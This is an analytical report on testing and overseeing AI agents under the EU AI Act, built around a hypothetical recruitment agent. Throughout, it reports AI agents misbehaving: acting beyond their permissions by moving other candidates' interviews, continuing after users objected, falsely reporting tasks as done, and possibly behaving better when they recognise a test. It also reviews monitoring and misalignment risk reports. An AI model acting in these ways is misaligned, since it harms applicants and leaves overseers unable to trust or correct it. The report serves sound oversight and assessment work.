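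The reversibility requirement also restricts the test. A candidate who has read a rejection may already have accepted another job, so the agent can't send real rejections during the test without a recruiter's approval.

In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended Article 60 to high-risk systems under the product laws in Section A of Annex I. They also added Article 60a for the laws in Section B, which govern aviation and, since the amendment, machinery. Under Article 60a, member states decide whether to allow real-world testing. A state that allows it must adopt a framework with detailed requirements and notify the Commission before applying the framework. Of the two articles, only Article 60 applies to the recruitment agent.

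### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a provider develop and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed to. Every member state must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. If the testing includes real-world conditions, the omnibus makes the real-world testing plan part of the sandbox plan, which saves some paperwork.

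The attraction for a small provider is that the authority explains what it expects. The authority also doesn't fine a provider for breaches of the act if the provider follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, though the provider remains liable for harm to others. At the end, the provider receives a report on the activities and their results, which market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take positively into account. However, the report gives no presumption of conformity and is only as informative as the tests in the plan. If the authority and the provider spent six months only reviewing procedures, the report would contain no more evidence of the agent's behavior than the provider's own manual.

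The omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level, with priority access for smaller companies. This sandbox covers systems that the office supervises, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. The recruitment agent runs on another company's model, so its provider would normally have to apply to a national sandbox.

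Timing may be a bigger obstacle. If a sandbox opened on the last permitted day, the provider would have only four months before the rules for recruitment systems apply. A six-month test started then would finish in February 2028, two months too late to inform the first assessment. The provider would do better to use Article 60 directly, unless its country's sandbox opens early.

### Running the agent beside the recruiters

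A cautious first step is to run the agent on live applications without carrying out its decisions. The employer's recruiters handle every application as usual. The agent receives a copy of each one as it arrives and reads the live calendar, but its bookings, emails and rejections go into a holding file. The recruiters don't see that file, because it could influence their decisions. This probably counts as testing in real-world conditions even though it affects no one's application, so the provider submits a plan and asks applicants for consent.

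Suppose 4,000 applicants agree over several months. The provider compares what the agent tried to do with what it did in the earlier test on 4,000 past applications:

| Action | Earlier test | Beside the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 3,600 (90%) | 3,580 (89.5%) |
| Invite to interview | 320 (8%) | 330 (8.3%) |
| Refer to a recruiter | 80 (2%) | 90 (2.3%) |
| Try to move another candidate's interview | 2 (0.05%) | 14 (0.35%) |

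Chance could easily explain the small differences in the top three rows, but it is a poor explanation for the difference in the last row. If the true rates were equal, the live run would have at least 14 of the 16 attempts only about once in 480 times. At 50,000 applications a year, the test rate implies about 25 attempts a year, and the live rate implies 175.

The provider should have written down beforehand how large a difference it would accept. Under the car regulators' original factor of 2.1, the agent fails on this action, because its rate is seven times as high in real use as in the test. The provider might find in the logs that the live calendar was fuller than the copy, or that managers took slots while the agent was writing its invitation. It can then build such situations into its test, remove the agent's permission to move interviews, and run both stages again.

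Comparing action rates takes little work because no one has to judge who deserved an interview. It can also reveal that the model recognized the test. If the model behaved better in the copy because something there looked artificial, its rates should change when it works on live data. But matching rates don't rule out errors that are equally common in both settings.

When an agent screens job applicants, comparing its decisions with those of recruiters helps to find its mistakes. If the agent and the recruiters disagree about 240 of 4,000 applicants, a panel that spends ten minutes on each can review them in 40 hours. The panel should also review a random sample of the cases where they agree, because both may have rejected the same qualified person.

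In this arrangement, the agent still never encounters the real consequences of its actions. The holding file has to return confirmations for bookings that don't exist, and candidates can't reply because the agent's emails are never sent. If the results are good, the provider can move to a smaller stage in which the agent books real interviews for people who have agreed to take part. Its rejections should stay in the holding file until a recruiter has read them.

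## Testing whether human oversight works

In the last stage of the real-world test, the agent's rejections stay in a holding file until a recruiter has read them. This protects applicants only if the recruiter notices the mistaken rejections. A provider can show an assessor a stop button, an approval prompt and a training certificate without knowing whether the people overseeing the agent would catch an error.

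Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14, the act's clause on oversight. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer is trained and knows people tend to trust AI too much. In an empirical test, overseers would supervise the system for a set time while someone measured whether they detected errors and overrode them correctly. Checklists take few resources, but an auditor using one can approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments need people who know how to run them, and the results may not carry over to another workplace.

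Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives unclear results. For an agent, waiting for unclear results seems too late, because a checklist can clearly confirm that there is a stop button even if nobody presses it in time. The oversight standard is still a draft, and they also warn that without concrete standards a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

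### Why agents are harder to oversee

A recruiter who uses ranking software can study the list for as long as they like before acting on it, but the recruitment agent may read an application, rank it and send an email within a minute. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies what went wrong in 695 cases. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect, so a stop button would have been little use. In 42, an attempt to intervene or to return control to a person failed, and in 25 of these the agent carried on or went further although the user had objected. These are collected incidents, so they don't show how common such failures are.

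The overseer may also be looking at a false report. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which deployed agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system contradicted their reports. The review screen should therefore show the calendar entry and the sent message, taken directly from the calendar and the email server.

### Experiments with recruiters

The closest experiment to the recruitment example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier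 task. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Those who decided alone somewhat favored women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI the professionals discriminated against women. The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and such a warning would satisfy a checklist.

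Participants absorbed some of the AI's bias even though they disregarded much of its advice, so blind obedience doesn't explain the result. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, participants picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of the over-reliance that Article 14 mentions. In later interviews, some participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

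*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on race. In it, 528 people picked candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, with recommendations from a simulated language model. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when the AI was biased, their choices took on its bias. In both experiments, people were poor at filtering out discrimination. An employer that relies on its recruiters to correct a biased agent would need evidence that they do.

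### Experiments with programmers

Programmers already oversee agents every day, and their errors are easier to score. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

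Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five, so an assessor would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they were. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time the repair took. Better programmers caught more defects, but people who often delegated work to AI agents did not.

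Permission requests give the reviewer a smaller question, and people seem to answer it with less thought. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for approval by default before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests.

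That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read some of what they are asked to approve, although people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests or approve them out of habit. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so adding human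 review to the check would have raised the total blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so real users might be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to match the check.

### Fink's argument about blame

Oversight that fails can harm the overseer as well as the applicant. Melanie Fink, a law professor who wrote a commentary on Article 14, points out that officials may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions while lacking the time or understanding to influence them. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that she calls this "setting the human up for failure". As Nannini and colleagues summarize her account, the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures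 they could not realistically have prevented. An organization that relies on its overseer may also relax its other safeguards.

Suppose a recruiter has 30 seconds to review each rejection and approves a wrong one. The log records the recruiter's name beside the mistake, and both the employer and the provider can cite that record. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The recruiter has the power to refuse the rejection but has almost no access to the relevant information in 30 seconds.

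Fink would keep human oversight. She argues that people are poor at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but can give an affected person a hearing. For the recruitment agent, that would mean a named recruiter who hears applicants' complaints and can reopen a case.

One reply is that an agent's actions don't all need the same oversight. Nannini and colleagues propose setting the level of oversight for each action just before the agent carries it out, based on the type of action and its circumstances. An agent screening applicants for a driving job could reject someone with no license on its own and refer someone just below the cutoff to a recruiter. The recruiter would see fewer cases and have more time for each.

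This answers the complaint about workload fairly well, but it relies on the system to identify its own risky cases. An agent that misreads a foreign diploma with high confidence will never refer that applicant to the recruiter. Nannini and colleagues also concede that no existing enforcement software adjusts oversight this finely. Nor does this approach show whether recruiters catch the errors in the cases they do receive, which determines whether it is fair to blame them for the ones they miss. If recruiters catch 5% of the errors under the conditions their employer gave them, the employer can hardly blame them for the other 95%. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, advises organizations to allow enough time for review and not to use overseers as a fallback when the system fails.

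### When the person steps in

A person can review the agent's work afterwards, watch it live or approve actions beforehand. If the agent rejects 45,000 of 50,000 applicants a year and a careful review takes ten minutes, the costs differ greatly:

| Form of oversight | What the recruiter does | Hours a year | Too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards | Checks 2,000 random rejections | 333 | Every rejection in the sample, because the applicant has already read it |
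| Live monitoring | Watches the agent during office hours and can stop it | About 2,000 | Any action that finishes before the recruiter reacts |
| Approval beforehand | Reads every rejection before it goes out | 7,500 | Earlier steps, such as opening a medical file |

Reviewing a sample takes the least work and is good for finding patterns, such as trouble with one kind of diploma, which the provider can then fix for later applicants. But Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing afterwards is not enough where irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls for people to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because reviewers who see only the outputs miss errors. However, watching an agent for 2,000 hours is tedious, and when an agent works in seconds, the watcher has little time to understand what it is doing.

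Requiring a person's approval before an agent acts can stop the action in time, but the reviews take many hours. At ten minutes a rejection, they would take 7,500 hours, a year's work for more than four full-time recruiters. At 30 seconds a rejection, they would take 375 hours, and an employer will be tempted to allow no more than that. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that the violation may already have occurred in the steps before the approval request, and that someone can steer an agent to that point through a series of steps that each look harmless. They propose that software evaluate the whole run, request approval selectively, and show the reviewer the relevant history.

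The better the agent identifies its doubtful cases, the fewer cases the provider needs to send for human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, a difference that an accuracy score wouldn't have revealed. At 50,000 applications a year, such a gap would mean 4,800 more reviews, or 800 hours at ten minutes each.

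For the recruitment agent, it looks best to have recruiters approve the doubtful rejections and check a random sample of the rest during the one-day hold, while a correction can still reach the applicant in time. The agent can keep booking other interviews meanwhile, since only the steps that depend on a pending decision have to wait.

### Planting errors in the normal workload

Anthropic's trial is easy to adapt. Over several weeks, the provider mixes 60 known errors into the cases that recruiters review anyway. At a rate of one error per 50 cases, the trial takes 3,000 cases and adds ten hours of work. Some planted cases are rejections of people who meet every requirement. In others, an email contains someone else's details, or the agent reports a booking that isn't in the calendar. The applicants are invented, and a filter stops any planted action that a recruiter approves, so a missed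 error harms nobody.

Someone outside the review team keeps the list. The recruiters know that planted errors appear occasionally, but not when. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, with software that adds images of fictional weapons to scans of real bags.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a provider could raise its score by planting errors close together.

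If the recruiters catch 42 of the 60 errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. That interval is too narrow if one recruiter handled most of the errors or if the errors were variations on one mistake. The choice of errors affects the result at least as much. In the programming study, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The provider should therefore draw the errors from its risk register and the agent's real failures, and write down the mix before the trial starts.

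The provider also measures how long each intervention took. If six of the 42 catches came after the one-day hold expired, the recruiters prevented only 36 of the 60 errors, or 60%.

Finally, it counts false alarms, because a recruiter who overrules every rejection would catch all the wrongful ones. Suppose the recruiters also overrule the agent in 147 of the 2,940 ordinary cases. A panel spends about 25 hours reviewing these and finds that the agent was wrong in 27. The other 120 are false alarms, about 4% of the cases the agent handled correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time they take. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant takes an hour, so 120 false alarms could take up to 120 hours of managers' time.

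### From the catch rate to the agent's limit

The provider can now say that these recruiters, with this screen and this workload, caught about 70% of these kinds of errors. It had set its limit of 200 wrongful rejections a year by assuming that the agent alone would make 500 and that referring 2,500 doubtful cases to a recruiter would prevent 300. That requires the recruiter to catch all 300. At 70%, 90 of them get through and the total is 290. Across the interval for the catch rate, the total ranges from about 260 to 330.

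Referring another 2,500 cases wouldn't fix this. The referred cases would then include 350 wrongful rejections, and recruiters would miss 105 of them. With the 150 that the agent never refers, 255 wrongful rejections would go uncorrected. The provider has to improve the agent or the review screen, give recruiters more time, or admit that it can't meet its own limit.

Testing may show that a provider shouldn't rely on the human reviewer. While the AI Act was still a draft, Walter (2023), a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, proposed testing oversight and not relying on it where tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. A software check will probably catch an error like sending details to the wrong address more reliably than a tired recruiter. Article 14 would still require the provider to give people the means to oversee the agent, but the provider couldn't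 claim that their oversight reduces a risk when it doesn't.

### Testing the employer's recruiters

The provider's trial measures only the people who took part in it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the law makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, and the deployer responsible for choosing competent people to oversee it. The provider must also make overseers aware of over-reliance, even though it arises among the deployer's staff. If the provider's testers reviewed 40 cases a day in a quiet room and the employer's recruiters review 200 between phone calls, the 70% figure may not apply to the recruiters.

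The provider could sell the agent with a set of planted errors and state in the instructions the workload at which it measured the catch rate. Each employer would run the trial in its first months of use and again when staff or workload change, after consulting employee representatives where national law requires it. The first assessment takes place before these results exist, but an assessor can check at one pilot employer that the set works.

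Repeating the trial may also improve the oversight. In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round. They then saw their results and fixed 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of the gain. Seeing trial results would also give some feedback to recruiters who rarely learn whether a rejection was right.

A small employer will get only a rough estimate. If its recruiters catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the interval for their true detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%. But 20 errors are enough to reveal a serious problem. If the recruiters catch only 6, the interval's upper end is about 52%, which is lower than any rate the provider's own trial would lead the employer to expect.

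## Assembling the technical file and judging it

Under the AI Act, a provider that has tested its agent and the people overseeing it must put the results in the technical documentation, where an assessor can check them. The provider draws up this file before release, keeps it up to date and holds it for ten years after the system goes on sale. Article 11 requires the file to "demonstrate" that the system complies, so describing the system is not enough.

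### What Annex IV asks for

Annex IV sets the file's minimum contents in nine points, and most of them ask for descriptions:

| Point | Contents | Evidence of what the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, version, connected software, instructions for use | None, but the version ties test results to the product |
| 2(a)–(f) | Development, design, data, oversight measures, planned changes | None |
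| 2(g) | Test procedures and data, metrics, test logs, signed and dated test reports | Direct |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | None |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, including accuracy for particular groups of people | Figures that need test results behind them |
| 4 | Why the chosen metrics suit the system | None |
| 5 | The risk management system | None |
| 6 | Changes over the system's lifetime | None |
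| 7 | Standards applied, or the solutions used instead | None |
| 8 | The declaration of conformity | None |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring after release | None yet |

Nearly all the behavioral evidence is in point 2(g). A provider could write the other points well without ever running the agent. The descriptions in them are still useful, because nobody can interpret a test result without knowing what the agent is for and which tools it had.

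Point 2(g) requires "all test reports", signed by the people responsible. On the natural reading, a provider that failed three final tests and passed the fourth has to include four reports, so the assessor can see how many attempts it took.

Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and the Digital Omnibus extended this option to small mid-cap companies. The Commission must produce a form, which companies that choose the simplified route must use and notified bodies must accept. Accepting the form presumably doesn't mean accepting whatever a company writes in it, since companies of every size must demonstrate compliance. If the form has a box for "summary of testing" but no place for logs, the file will lack the logs, which are the part an assessor most needs.

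### The safety case

Annex IV lists what the technical file must contain but doesn't require the provider to explain how the contents show compliance. An assessor could receive 900 relevant pages and still have to work out which test supports which requirement. Engineers in other industries solve this with a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. They break the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result, a log or an inspection to support it.

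Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to argue that its own installation is safe, which is harder to do by rote than ticking off a general list of rules.

People can still assemble a technical file by rote. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left about 40% of the hazards open.

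Critics of safety cases conclude from failures like this one that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. This seems right, and a provider writing about its own agent has the same temptation. One partial remedy is for the provider to write under each claim what evidence would prove it false, and then look for that evidence.

### One claim, from the argument to the log

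Suppose the recruitment agent's provider claims that the agent never sends a rejection without a recorded reason. The provider first has to define "recorded reason" and "rejection". A reason counts as recorded if the applicant database has an entry for that application, made before the message was sent, that names a requirement the applicant didn't meet. A rejection is any message that tells applicants they are no longer being considered, however politely it is worded.

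The provider has put a small program, the gate, between the agent and the email server. The gate releases a rejection only if it finds a reason in the database. The claim then depends on four smaller ones: the agent has no other way to send a rejection, the gate recognizes rejections, the gate blocks those without a reason, and the provider tested the same version it is selling.

For one application, the raw records might look like this:

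| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07 | Agent's log | Reads application 20417 |
| 10:42:31 | Applicant database | Stores reason: no forklift license |
| 10:42:32 | Gate's log | Finds the reason and releases the message |
| 10:42:33 | Email server's log | Accepts the rejection for delivery |

In the provider's test on 4,000 past applications, the agent rejected 3,600 people. An assessor can pick 50 of the rejection emails at random from the email server's log and trace each one back to its recorded reason. The sample has to come from the log because an assessor who started from the recorded reasons and looked for the matching emails would never find a rejection that had no reason.

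Even 3,600 rejections without a failure wouldn't justify the word "never", because they are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.08%, or some 37 unexplained rejections among the 45,000 the agent sends each year. Only the gate can justify "never", so the provider also needs to test the gate directly by submitting blank reasons, reasons filed under the wrong application and reasons that arrive a second too late.

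Breaking up the claim also shows where to look for problems. If the agent can cancel appointments, the calendar software may automatically email the candidate about the cancellation. That message bypasses the gate, and a candidate whose interview is canceled without a new date has in effect been rejected. Nothing in the gate's log would look wrong. An assessor would find the problem by comparing the claim that the gate is the only way out with the list of the agent's permissions.

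A provider with a file made only of policies can offer something at every step, and none of it is about the agent:

| What the assessor has to establish | File with evidence | File of policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no other way to send a rejection | Exported permissions, and a record of refused attempts | "Access follows the principle of least privilege" |
| The gate recognizes rejections | Results on several hundred differently worded messages | "Staff review message templates every year" |
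| The gate blocks rejections without a reason | Results of deliberate attempts to get past it | "A reason must be recorded before every rejection" |
| This is the version on sale | The same version identifier on every record | "Changes follow the change management procedure" |

The chain of evidence breaks at the first row. The policies support the claim that the provider forbids unexplained rejections, but no document shows that the agent doesn't send them.

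The claim also does not cover whether the recorded reasons are true. An agent that records "no forklift license" for every applicant, including those who have one, would satisfy it. To support a separate claim that the reasons are true, people need to compare a sample of them with the CVs.

### Evidence about a model someone else built

The claim about recorded reasons needs no information about the underlying model, because ordinary software enforces it. But the claim that the agent wrongly rejects fewer than 0.4% of applicants depends on how that model, which the provider didn't build, reads a CV.

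Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The 2026 amendment explicitly adds AI models to the list of supplies. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

Article 25(2) would apply if the company had instead bought a finished office agent and relabeled it as a recruitment tool. The company would then become the provider of a high-risk system, and the original maker would have to cooperate. Under the amended text, this cooperation includes, where relevant, providing documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. But the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned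 into a high-risk one, so a cautious maker will say so in its terms.

The recruitment agent's provider comes under Article 25(4), which has no such list, so the provider has to negotiate for each item. It should ask for an exact version identifier, notice before the model changes, and access to the old version for long enough to repeat a test. It should also ask what went wrong in the tests run by the model's developer. A small software company has little leverage over a large AI developer, so it will probably get the standard terms.

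If the model's maker discloses little, the provider can still run its own tests, but they won't show whether the training data included similar test material, whether the maker has noticed the model behaving differently when it recognizes a test, or why the model misreads one kind of diploma. Public investigations supply some of the missing information, as UK AISI's work on Mythos 5 did for hacking, but one covering forklift licenses is unlikely. The provider should state these gaps in the file. It can also base as many claims as possible on software it controls, as it did with the gate.

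Makers have reasons to disclose little. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to give selected outsiders deep access and let them publish their conclusions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The resulting reviews are among the few public examples of outsiders judging a documented safety argument about AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The section is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it, including claims about experience with earlier models and the results of an alignment assessment.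 The listed limitations include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

On 20 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

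The conclusion was probably right, but much of the argument for it was weak. This matters because the next model may be more capable, so the ground METR accepted is temporary. The recruitment agent's file could have the same flaw. If the only reason the agent has never sent an applicant's details to a stranger is that it can't write to strangers, a file that attributes this to the model's careful training will mislead whoever later decides whether to widen the agent's permissions.

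The internal version of the report contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have had no way of knowing that they were rating the monitoring too highly. An assessor should therefore ask for the underlying cases and choose which to read.

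This voluntary review of a developer's claims about risk was not a conformity assessment. METR applied no legal requirements and could not keep a model off the market. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

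METR has also rejected an argument outright. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Staff beliefs about the models are some evidence, but they are weak support for such a strong claim.

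Even when evaluators get more access, evidence can still be withheld from the public. METR's evaluators saw extensive non-public data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

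The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that such arguments are ready for auditing. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This seems a fair description of claims about catastrophe, but claims about a recruitment agent are easier to check. For example, a single rejection email with no recorded reason would refute the claim that the agent records a reason for every rejection.

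### Deriving requirements from the documentation

Before a provider can argue that it meets the requirements, it must work out what they mean for its product. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, evaluated TERE4AI, an open-source tool for this task. The tool stores the amended AI Act as a network of duties. A language model reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about the system, each backed by a quotation. A person can correct these facts before a fixed script assigns the risk level. The language model then writes requirements for that system, each with a citation to the duty it comes from.

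The researchers ran the tool on two public projects, one of which ranks résumés for hiring, and it produced 250 requirements. Five AI ethics experts rated a random sample of 37 requirements from Articles 9 to 15. The majority found all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear, and 36 specific to the system.

These are good results for a drafting aid, but they have several limits. The experts weren't lawyers, and they checked each requirement against the clause it cites but didn't look for missing requirements. Nearly every score was a four or a five out of five, so the ratings can't separate the better requirements from the weaker ones. A second AI model judged the same sample and agreed with the experts no more often than a judge that rated everything highly would have. The team recruited the experts through its own network and didn't compare its tool with a competing one.

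For an agent, the bigger limit is that the tool reads documentation but never code. For the hiring project it read three files, and 38 of the 44 facts it looks for remained unknown. Five of the 18 sampled hiring requirements name program files that no expert opened. If the recruitment agent's documentation doesn't mention that it can cancel appointments, the tool can't derive a requirement about cancellations. A provider could give the tool a description, receive requirements, and have another model write documents that satisfy them without ever running the agent. One expert made a similar point about a requirement to draw up the file: "creating a technical dossier alone does not operationally enable or assign human oversight".

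### Signs that a file is only paperwork

An assessor with limited time can look for a few warning signs before reading closely. The best is probably a file that reports no failed tests. An agent with half the permitted rate of wrongful rejections passes the provider's 4,000-run test about 72% of the time. If a file covers ten limits and the agent has the same chance on each, it will pass all ten at the first attempt only about 4% of the time. A very good agent could pass them all, but the assessor should ask to see any discarded runs.

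A threshold counts only if it is dated and the provider wrote it down before the results came in. Anyone can type an earlier date into a document, so a provider that wants its date to be believed can buy a qualified electronic time stamp, which EU law presumes to be accurate. Getting the stamp before the test begins costs very little and shows that the document already existed.

Test reports should identify the model version, instructions, tools and permissions that the provider tested. A report that names only "the agent" could describe an earlier version. The assessor can pick one scenario from the file and ask the provider to rerun it on the named version. A provider that can't may have changed the agent since then, or may not have kept the test.

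If every sentence would still be true after the assessor replaced the product's name with that of a credit-scoring system, the text contains nothing specific to this product. Percentages given without the number of runs are suspicious for the same reason, and so is a risk register in which every hazard is closed. None of these signs proves that the agent is bad, since a careful engineer can keep poor records. To find out whether the problem is the agent or only its records, the assessor can choose one figure, such as the 0.4%, and ask for the list of rejections the panel judged wrongful, with the log of each run.

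## Who examines the agent, and whether there are enough examiners

The assessor who reads the recruitment agent's file will probably be a colleague of the people who wrote it, because under the AI Act most providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Only some systems go to a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to do these assessments. There seem to be very few notified bodies in late 2026.

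### Which systems go to a notified body

Article 43 assigns the procedure according to the reason a system is high-risk. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, map the routes in detail. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of examiners. Their article describes the rules as they stood before the Digital Omnibus, whose changes this table includes:

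| Why the system is high-risk | Who examines it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider, by internal control (Annex VI) |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body (Annex VII) |
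| Toys, lifts, medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, using parts of Annex VII |
| Cars, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, with no procedure from the AI Act |

Biometrics here means identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories by their physical traits, or inferring their emotions. If the police or an immigration authority will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

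Recruitment agents fall under point 4 of Annex III, as Nannini and colleagues note, so their providers must use internal control. A provider can still hire an outside tester, but no outsider can certify the agent under the act.

Delays in the standards increase demand for notified bodies. A company that sells face recognition can't choose internal control until it has standards to apply. Some product laws also let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a high-risk product may use that option only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements on the system. The one standard cited so far covers the provider's quality management, so nobody can meet that condition yet.

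Jacobs and colleagues make a more basic objection, that the route for products leaves out any risk the AI itself adds. An AI component makes a product high-risk only if the law covering that product already requires an outside examination. If a manufacturer builds an agent into a product that has never needed an outside examiner, the product usually still won't need one.

### What the provider checks under internal control

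*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, as reproduced by SpringLex, sets out three checks for the provider. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design and development process and the monitoring after release are consistent with that documentation.

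None of this involves running the agent. The last check comes closest, but it compares the documentation with how the company works. A provider could state in its file that the agent never moves another candidate's interview, and complete the whole procedure without testing the agent on a full calendar.

The assessment can still include behavioral evidence, because Article 9 requires tests before release and Annex IV requires the test reports in the file. A conscientious reviewer could not approve a file without them. But nobody has to repeat a test, and the engineer who designed the tests may also judge the results. A provider that wants more from internal control could ask an employee outside the development team to pick 50 scenarios from the file and rerun them, which might take an afternoon.

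Once the provider has finished, it signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

### What a notified body can do under Annex VII

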